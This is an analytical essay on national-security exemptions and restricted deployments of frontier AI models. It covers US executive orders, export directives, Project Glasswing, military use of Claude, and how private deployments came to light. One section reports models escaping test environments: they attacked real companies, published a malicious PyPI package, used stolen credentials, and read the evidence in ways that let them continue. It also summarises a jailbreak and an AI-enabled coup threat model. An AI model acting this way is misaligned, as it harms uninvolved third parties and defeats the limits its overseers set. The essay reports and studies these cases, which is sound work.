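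President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text. It tells officials to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could do three things:

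- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

The order puts the 30-day review before selected partners get the model, though press accounts often described it as a review before public release. The government would get the model first, then the partners, and then perhaps the public. The word "other" also implies that the government is itself a trusted partner. The order thus makes restricted deployment a normal stage in releasing a powerful model, whereas a strict no-deploy pledge would prohibit it.

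The order is also meant to extend access to covered models, where appropriate, to state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals and community banks. These organizations might use the models to protect their networks, but community banks, for example, are not usually considered national security agencies. An exemption for every deployment the order encourages would therefore be much wider than one for defense.

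The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless warns that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary steps. It also highlights the choice of an intelligence agency to lead the evaluation of commercial models.

The memorandum of June 5 concerns the government's own use. It gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The stated aim was to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. A classified annex was due within 90 days.

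The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on. A company may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year.

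Trump's memorandum, which replaced one that President Biden issued in 2024, forbids using AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's references to civil liberties as "lip service".

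### From voluntary review to approved customers

One week after the memorandum, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a binding directive under export-control law that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

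Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Officials may have had evidence that Anthropic hadn't seen, but they had not published any.

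For pledges, the directive's scope is as important as its justification. It covered a public model, a restricted one and some internal use, so it went further than most no-deploy pledges would. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but argued that the process should be set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said this directive didn't meet that standard.

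Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. No US administration had made such a request before a model's release. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. OpenAI put it more mildly in its public statement, saying only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company also described a process in which it supplied names and officials gave feedback. This apparently gave the government an informal veto, with no published rules for using it.

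OpenAI complied but said it didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees much the same in a memo. OpenAI's position shows that a company can accept a government's need to test a model without wanting officials to choose its other customers. An exemption for national security use doesn't require giving officials that choice, because it only requires that the state can be a customer.

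Critics thought the government had in effect begun to license models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the system an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan also cite the worry that officials could discriminate between companies, which had no way to appeal.

### The unpublished framework

On August 4, officials met at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to discuss a draft of the review framework that the June order had required. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

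Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people familiar with the talks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models (those whose weights developers don't publish) if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. One source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies would submit models nearly ready to launch, and a group of officials, rather than a single agency, would review them.

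During the review, the models would reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and developers would have to limit their own employees' access. If that is accurate, the government would be asking for more restraint on internal use than firm A promised firm B, though only for 30 days.

The White House finalized the framework in August but hadn't released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders couldn't answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect safety testing, because the UK's AI Security Institute helped test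 Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release.

The separate accord that Trump and six companies signed in September has been more visible. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals on December 3, and that companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. An auditor might eventually be able to confirm that a company has a classified deployment without revealing the deployment's purpose, but the accord doesn't appear to promise this.

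### When testing becomes use

Government testing began well before the June order. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on how to evaluate the models and reduce their risks. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its work now centers on national security, according to RUSI.

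CAISI's testing is evaluation access, so it wouldn't break even a strict pledge not to deploy. CAISI is part of a civilian department and doesn't spy on foreign governments or run military operations, so it has little reason to keep using a model once it has learned what the model can do.

The difference is less clear when an intelligence agency does the testing. Suppose NSA staff test whether a model can find flaws in a router that a foreign government uses. If it finds one, they have learned something about the model and also gained a way into the router. They could report the flaw to the manufacturer, which would help defenders, or keep it secret and use it for spying, in which case the test was also part of the agency's ordinary work. The US government has an established procedure for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it finds, so agencies do face this choice.

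The June order doesn't require the government to use its 30 days of access only for testing. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and other matters, so a developer could negotiate a ban on operational use, but the order doesn't impose one. The reported framework, with its launch-ready models and access logs, sounds more like testing than deployment to a customer. Even so, the memorandum encourages agencies to adopt new models quickly, and the staff who test a model one month could be using it for their missions the next.

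Firms A and B could deal with this by setting terms for government tests. They might require testers to work separately from operational units and to report any flaws for repair, with access ending on an agreed date. An agency might have good reasons to refuse those terms, but A should then treat it as a customer.

### What a vendor can refuse

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that one company has only limited control over what a military customer does. Anthropic could refuse a contract that lacked its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk and moved the work to its competitors.

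Anthropic's refusal therefore changed the Pentagon's supplier but may have had little effect on what the Pentagon could do. OpenAI says it can leave its contract if the government breaks the terms. Under the June memorandum, however, agencies are supposed to ensure that no company can stop them from using a system they depend on. Officials could think that a right to end a contract abruptly gives a company that power.

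The memorandum doesn't specify whether declining to supply a model would count as a "pattern of conduct". A developer that withholds its strongest model from everyone hasn't disabled anything, but one with other government contracts would have to consider that withholding might count. RUSI argues that a firm already labeled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse even "voluntary" access.

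A joint pledge would give vendors more bargaining power, since the Pentagon couldn't switch suppliers if every leading developer had made the same promise. For the same reason, a government would probably tolerate one company's refusal more easily than a pledge by the whole industry. The best practical argument for the exemption is probably that a pledge is more likely to survive if it leaves out defense.

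### The danger of exclusive access

A pledge that withholds a model from everyone except the state could make the state, or a few people within it, much more powerful. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who try to seize power have usually needed the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Advanced AI could remove this important check by doing much of their work.

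The paper describes three ways this could happen. AI systems could be loyal to the head of a government or company, with no obligation to obey the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking and developing weapons, which would give it an advantage that courts, legislators and rival officials couldn't match.

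The third of these dangers applies most directly to a national security exemption. An agency gains little exclusive power from its contract if the public and businesses can use a similar model, but the stricter a pledge is toward everyone else, the more exclusive the exempted agency's access becomes. The memorandum could make this worse, because it aims to remove a vendor's ability to shut down a model that officials are misusing.

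Supporters of an exemption can reasonably reply that if firm A refuses every customer, its executives and staff still have the model, and they aren't accountable to voters. Davidson and colleagues worry about company leaders as well as heads of state. Giving a lawful government access could weaken a company's monopoly on the strongest AI.

But replacing one monopoly with another would help little. The paper recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups, buying military AI from more than one provider, and preventing any one person from directing enough military systems to stage a coup. The memorandum calls for multiple vendors and stresses the chain of command, but it doesn't mention giving Congress or the courts comparable tools. An exemption would be safer if legislators' own technical staff could also use the model, and if the contract required the model to refuse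 plainly illegal orders.

### How a foreign rival would see it

Suppose firm B is in another country. B's government might not mind much if A's model helped twenty companies write software, but it would probably mind a great deal if the model helped a foreign military find targets or break into the government's networks. A pledge with this exemption would therefore allow the deployment that B's government finds most threatening while ruling out less threatening ones.

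Arms control usually restricts military uses and permits civilian ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans toxic chemicals as weapons but permits them for industry, medicine and research. A pledge with a defense exemption would do the reverse. If a developer in one country supplied its military under the exemption, another country's government might tell its own developer to do the same, and each country could cite the other's deployment as a reason for more.

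Companies can answer that only states can negotiate limits on armies. A pledge about commercial deployment might still reduce misuse by criminals and slow competition for customers, even if it doesn't reduce military rivalry. That is a fair defense of a modest pledge, but firms that make one shouldn't present it as a pause in the use of dangerous models.

Allies may lose trust as well. RUSI argues that the Fable 5 directive showed foreign users that the United States could cut them off overnight. It expects such episodes to strengthen European plans for homegrown AI and make other countries more willing to rely on openly available models, including Chinese ones. RUSI adds that government ties can bring a developer valuable contracts. An exemption for defense would therefore still give A a commercial advantage over B.

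### Secrecy and public debate

RUSI objects more broadly that invoking "national security" takes decisions about access out of ordinary politics. It contrasts the American order, whose threshold is classified, with the EU AI Act, a published law that lets the EU's AI Office demand information and evaluate general-purpose models.

On September 9, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 27 other organizations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the review framework. They argued that secrecy would weaken public trust, disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and leave Congress to write AI laws without seeing the administration's rules.

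The organizations accepted that the government might have good reasons to keep parts of the framework confidential, which largely answers the argument that publication would help adversaries. A precise list of the hacking abilities that trigger a review might help them, but it is hard to see how they would benefit from knowing which agency makes the decision or how a company can appeal.

Representative Lori Trahan has gone further, arguing, as Nolan reports, that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A defense agency could then still use models in secret, but it wouldn't also control the rules on who else gets them.

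### Firm A's defense contract

If A and B wrote a defense exemption into their pledge, A doesn't break the pledge by supplying the defense agency. A doesn't have to describe the agency's work to B, but B should know that the exemption exists and that A may be using it.

A and B's actual pledge has no such clause, so the answer should depend on how the agency got the model. If a court or a lawful government order forced A to hand it over, A has a good excuse, and B could have foreseen that a state might do this. If A competed for the contract because it was profitable, nobody forced it to deploy the model. Supporters of an implied exemption would still excuse A, but B never agreed to an exemption, and A could have asked for one.

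The outside evaluator is still acceptable, even if it is a government center such as CAISI. The twenty companies and the bank don't qualify for the exemption. That wouldn't change if the government approved A's customer list, as with GPT-5.6, because the companies would still be using the model for their own business.

Even a written exemption should cover only defense work. If the agency passed the model to a police force or a civilian department, A would need another justification for that use, much as the EU AI Act would then apply. A would have trouble enforcing this limit on a classified network.

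## Whether limiting access limits the harm and the advantage

The disagreement over restricted deployments is partly about facts. If most harm comes from the number of users, Firm A's deployment to twenty companies does little harm, and A can say it has kept to the purpose of its pledge. If most harm comes from a few powerful customers or from the model itself, limiting access to a few customers protects people much less. Firm B also needs to know how much of A's commercial advantage depends on having many users.

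### A worked example

The numbers here are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that:

expected harm per year = number of users × chance that each causes harm × size of the harm

If a general release has a million users, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harmful incident in a given year, and each incident costs $10,000, the release would lead to about 1,000 incidents and $10 million in damage a year.

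A restricted deployment has twenty users with the same chance of causing harm. Because they run things like banks and power grids, their mistakes are ten thousand times larger and cost $100 million each. Together they would cause harm about once in fifty years, an average of $2 million a year.

The general release is therefore five times as harmful. But the restricted deployment would be more harmful if any one of the numbers used for it is more than five times too low, or if the public version is much safer than the restricted one.

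| Change to the assumptions | General release, harm per year | Restricted deployment, harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $10 million | $2 million |
| Vetting makes the twenty users ten times less likely to cause harm | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| The twenty users are ten times more likely to cause harm, because they give the model riskier work | $10 million | $20 million |
| The twenty users' mistakes are 100,000 times larger, not 10,000 | $10 million | $20 million |
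| Each of the twenty lets 500 employees use the model, and any of them can cause the larger harm | $10 million | $1 billion |
| The public version has safeguards that prevent 95% of harm, and the restricted version doesn't | $0.5 million | $2 million |

Very large multipliers are plausible for some real customers. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June 2026, it estimated that for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It chose them because they had the most to protect.

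A general release would reach the twenty big customers as well, so a real developer doesn't choose between these two groups. On the starting numbers, A's choice is between $12 million of expected harm from a general release and $2 million from a restricted deployment. Restricting access to a given model will nearly always look better than releasing it generally, unless the restricted version has weaker safeguards. But under the strict reading of the pledge, no customer would get the model, so A's restricted deployment adds $2 million of expected harm. A and B can easily misunderstand each other here, because A is comparing its preview to a general release and B is comparing it to no deployment.

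The formula's average of $2 million a year is also a poor guide if nobody can recover from the rare accident. The formula doesn't subtract any harm the model prevents, and it assumes that harm always starts with a user.

### Who actually gets access

Vetting should lower the chance that each user causes harm, but only if everyone using the model has been vetted. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview two weeks earlier, on the day Anthropic announced its plan to limit the model to selected companies, and had used it regularly since. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

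In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak at another company. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had found no evidence of an effect on its own core systems.

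The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, so this isn't a case of harm. It does show that the controls were weak, and that checking a customer such as Apple or Microsoft is different from checking everyone who can reach the model. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access across the participating companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He also thought China must already have got in, but that is a guess, because the episode doesn't show who else got past the controls.

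In the worked example, a leak like this adds only a few users, but they may be much more likely than vetted users to cause harm. Anthropic could at least shut intruders out once it found them, because the model was still on servers that it or its partners controlled.

Technical limits can prevent some misuse that vetting can't. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes three tiers of access that Anthropic introduced for vetted security teams in October 2026. On a test of 50 cyberattack tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards for ordinary users blocked every task at the first prompt. The safeguards for the lowest tier, which is meant for defensive work, blocked 46. Those for the next tier, which is for teams authorized to attack systems as a test, blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. So a developer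 can give defenders some extra help without giving them the model's full capabilities, but in the higher tiers it relies almost entirely on choosing customers well.

### Break-ins during tests

Several models broke into real systems in 2026 with no customer involved. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

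All three happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, where a model must break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but an outside testing partner's machines were connected by mistake.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
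- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company was real.

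The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in test records that its first search had missed. The incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A much broader search after that found no others as serious.

In July Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty setup, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September, it judged the models more harshly, concluding that they had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped only by luck, since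 it continued the attack in most reruns.

These were tests, which even the strict reading of a no-deploy pledge permits. Under the formula there was one user, the tester, who meant no harm. How often and how long the model ran mattered more. The three incidents in the first review came from six runs out of 141,006, and individual runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A single organization can evidently run a model often enough for a rare failure to happen several times. For a model that works by itself, the formula should use the amount of unsupervised work instead of the number of users.

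These results may not apply directly to customers, because the models had been told to attack something and ran without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's public models. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

However, this is less reassuring about restricted deployments than about public ones. Security customers often get restricted access because they want fewer safeguards, and some use the model for authorized attacks. Their work resembles the tests more than most people's use of Claude does. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These simulated rates may not carry over to the real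 world.

Better isolation would have prevented the incidents Anthropic found, but it wouldn't prevent every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate one at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### Claude in the Iran war

The US military's use of Claude shows how much can depend on one customer. The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, and American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a program for combining intelligence and planning strikes, with Claude built into it, according to a Washington Post report carried by The News. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is over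 340 a day. Dataconomy puts Maven's active users at more than 20,000, although it isn't clear how many of them used Claude.

Accounts differ on what Claude did there. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was used for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations, according to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarizing documents for the system. All three accounts may be true, each for different users.

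The most serious dispute is about a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence records hadn't been updated to reflect the change.

Albergotti's sources, among them former military officers, blamed the people who compile target lists years in advance. They thought AI might have caught the error, because public information showed the school. According to The Decoder, an analyst had written a note about the school in 2019, but the note never reached the target database. But Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that the site was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus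 Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Even if Maven recommended the school, that wouldn't show that Claude was involved, since Maven has many other parts. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still hadn't published them in late October. Anthropic can't settle the matter either, since Amodei said in June that the company doesn't know exactly how the military used its models (The Next Web, 2026). He believed that a human had made the final decision and that the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies.

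The case therefore can't give us a probability of harm to use in the formula. It does show that the harm can be enormous even with only one customer, and that the developer may not be able to find out whether its model contributed. Limiting the number of customers also doesn't reduce the harm from faster targeting. If the share of mistaken targets stays the same while the number of strikes rises, more civilians die, and reviewers who have to approve hundreds of targets a day may well miss more errors.

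The military used versions of Claude adapted for government, but anyone could buy similar models, so none of this required a model the public couldn't have. The danger came from what the customer used the model for.

### What Glasswing's partners found and fixed

Restricted access can also prevent harm, and the evidence comes mainly from Project Glasswing. In October Anthropic said the project had uncovered at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws had so far been rated critical or high in severity. The figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

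A flaw stops being dangerous only when someone fixes it and users install the fix. Mozilla is the clearest success. According to Anthropic's May update, it found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many flaws all the partners have fixed in total.

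Open-source projects have done much worse at fixing flaws. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record at the start of November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since early September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

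That comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because many of the findings are candidates that nobody has checked yet. The figures had improved by the end of November, when Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. When Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes its own software, the fix doesn't appear in the record.

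VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. But the count would also be low if defenders succeeded in fixing flaws before attackers learned of them, so it doesn't support one explanation over the other.

It is harder to tell how much of this needed a restricted model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic wants people to trust it without releasing details. Outside tests support Anthropic more than he acknowledges. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

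But business customers also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Anthropic says this went faster than the open-source work largely because the businesses were fixing their own code. If so, a head start is most useful to customers who can repair what they find. The open-source volunteers were short of people to write and check fixes, and a stronger model that finds more flaws doesn't solve that by itself.

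### What a few customers are worth

Firm B complained about A's advantage as well as the danger, and a single customer could matter a great deal to that advantage too. Suppose one of A's twenty companies is a research startup that uses the model to prove a famous conjecture in mathematics. Researchers with only public models would have been competing against a startup with a tool they couldn't buy.

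A would probably gain too, because a famous result is likely to be better advertising for a model than a test score. A would get this publicity even though outsiders might not be able to tell how much of the credit belonged to the model rather than the startup's staff, and even though someone with a good public model might have found the proof a few months later.

A wouldn't need a large program to get this kind of benefit. One capable customer and one striking result might be enough to persuade other customers to wait for A's model instead of buying B's.

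Revenue is harder to assess because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published separate sales figures for its restricted models. List prices are the best guide, but they are of little use without data on how much customers use the models and what discounts they get. Anthropic set aside credits for Glasswing's participants, which suggests that it wasn't mainly seeking quick income from the project.

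A restricted model may have commercial value beyond its own sales. RUSI argues that giving the US government early access can act as a "moat" that keeps competitors out. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". Publicity and official trust depend on who the customers are, so a preview with one or two well-known customers can bring a lot of both.

### Which harms depend on the number of users

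Limiting access works best against misuse by large numbers of ordinary people. A scam or a crude hacking attempt needs only a dishonest person with an account, and there will be far fewer of those among twenty vetted companies than among a million strangers. If A and B made their pledge mainly to prevent this kind of misuse, A's preview does little to undermine that purpose. The risk of leaked access also depends on how many people have it, so A should count employees and contractors rather than companies.

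Harm that the model causes by itself depends on how long it works unsupervised, which systems it can reach and what safeguards are running. The evaluator in the running example could cause more of this harm than many thousands of people asking for recipes. A pledge meant to prevent it would have to set rules for testing and for A's own staff, even if A had no customers.

The risk from the defense agency's use depends on the stakes and number of its decisions, so turning away a twenty-first company wouldn't make the agency's work safer. The bank adds a different risk because it holds one more copy of the weights that someone could steal and then give to any number of people. The danger that exclusive access helps a few people seize power grows as the list of customers gets shorter.

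Limiting access also limits only part of Firm A's advantage. Sales and feedback increase with use, though a few heavy users can supply a lot of both. Prestige and government contacts can come from a single deal, so B could fall behind even if A had only one customer.

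## How outsiders have learned of restricted deployments

Firm B can object to firm A's private customers only if it finds out about them. Outsiders have learned of restricted deployments from press releases, anonymous officials, former employees and, once, a storage error. The news took anywhere from days to years to come out.

### Seven cases

The table lists cases in the order that use began. Where the exact start is unknown, the delay shown is a minimum or maximum.

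| Case | Use began | Became public | Delay | How it first came out | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test of an early GPT-4 in India | 2022 | June 2024 | At least 17 months | A former OpenAI employee, speaking on the record | Microsoft, after first denying it |
| Pentagon tests of OpenAI models through Microsoft | 2023 | March 2026 | More than two years | Unnamed sources | Microsoft, but only that the government could buy the service in 2023 |
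| Claude Gov | March 2025 | June 2025 | About three months | Anthropic's announcement | Anthropic; the start date comes from a court order |
| Claude in the Venezuela operation | By January 3, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 41 days after the operation | Unnamed sources | Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon |
| Claude Mythos Preview with its first outside customers | Between February 24 and March 26, 2026 | March 26, 2026 | 30 days at most | An accidental data leak | Anthropic, the same day |
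| The National Security Agency's use of Mythos Preview | Unknown, but probably not before February 24, 2026 | April 19, 2026 | Probably 54 days at most | Unnamed sources | Neither Anthropic nor the agency |
| GPT-5.6 preview | June 26, 2026 | June 25, 2026 | None; the news came a day early | People who knew what OpenAI had told its staff | OpenAI |

Some of these cases are not strictly restricted deployments. The Pentagon's tests through Microsoft probably involved models that other businesses could buy, and the public already knew that Claude ran on classified networks when it heard about Venezuela. They are still useful examples because news of a withheld model would probably get out in similar ways.

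### A chatbot in India

In November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's public support forum about a chatbot named Sydney, which had told the user "you are irrelevant and doomed". The post attracted little notice for three months. Mollman (2023) reports in *You are irrelevant and doomed* that Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, spotted it in February 2023, after Microsoft launched a new Bing chatbot that behaved in much the same way. Schmidt added that the Microsoft representative on the forum had "no idea what's going on".

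Microsoft then acknowledged that it had begun testing Sydney, a chat feature "based on earlier models", in India in late 2020. It gave a similar statement to Al-Sibai, who reported it in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*. Neither statement mentioned GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before their public release. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, said in The New York Times that he had been told Microsoft ran its 2022 tests in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed the tests contained an unreleased version of GPT-4 (Roose, 2024).

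A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said the company had done "more research" and found that Bing "did run a small flight" (a trial on a portion of users) that mixed in results from an early GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later.

Kokotajlo's account was partly secondhand, so Microsoft's reversal matters a great deal. The first denial may have been an honest mistake, since a spokesman for a large company can't know about every small trial. But a firm that asked another firm directly about a rumored deployment might also get a sincere but wrong answer. The NZ Herald's reprint of the article still carries the original version, with the denial uncorrected.

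Microsoft's description of the joint board mentions GPT-4 as one of the models the board had reviewed. This was accurate, but it would not have alerted anyone to a trial before the review.

OpenAI's directors apparently weren't told either. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reports that an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. A rival firm would have been much less likely to hear about it.

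The India test reached ordinary users, who could see that the chatbot was behaving strangely but could not tell which model was producing the answers.

### The Pentagon and Microsoft's cloud

OpenAI's usage policy once banned military use of its models. In March 2026, Wired reported that the Pentagon had nevertheless experimented with them in 2023 through Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for selling OpenAI's models to businesses. According to Gizmodo, Wired's sources were anonymous, and Microsoft confirmed only that the service became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's own terms.

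AI Productivity's *The Pentagon Used OpenAI Models Through Microsoft Before the Military Ban Lifted* adds that those terms did not match OpenAI's restrictions, so officials could reportedly use the models under existing Azure contracts. The site is a weaker source than Wired, but its explanation is consistent with Microsoft's statement.

Anyone who relied on OpenAI's published policy in 2023 would have concluded that the Pentagon was not using OpenAI's models. Microsoft was the seller, so OpenAI may not have lied to anyone. Firm A could likewise give firm B a complete and honest list of its own customers while a cloud provider sold firm A's models to others.

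### Claude Gov and the Venezuela operation

Anthropic disclosed Claude Gov to attract more customers. In the announcement, it invited agencies to contact its public sector team. It didn't name the agencies already using the models or say when they had started.

The March 2025 date comes from the August 2026 court order in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Without the lawsuit, outsiders would still know that Claude Gov existed, but they might not know that the Pentagon had been using it for about three months before the announcement.

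People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the American military had used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026). The operation included bombing sites in Caracas. The military had access to Claude through Palantir, the maker of Maven. Anthropic said it could not comment on whether Claude had been used in any particular operation, and the Defense Department declined to comment.

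Reuters could not immediately verify the report that Claude was used in Venezuela. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites an Axios report that Anthropic later contacted Palantir to raise concerns about how Claude had been used. If so, Anthropic was relying on a contractor for information about its own model. The claim remains plausible but unconfirmed, and nobody has said publicly what Claude did in Venezuela.

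### Mythos Preview before its announcement

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, according to *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, which draws on the company's own documents. A small set of outside customers got the model later. The public first heard of it on March 26, about two weeks before Anthropic planned to disclose it.

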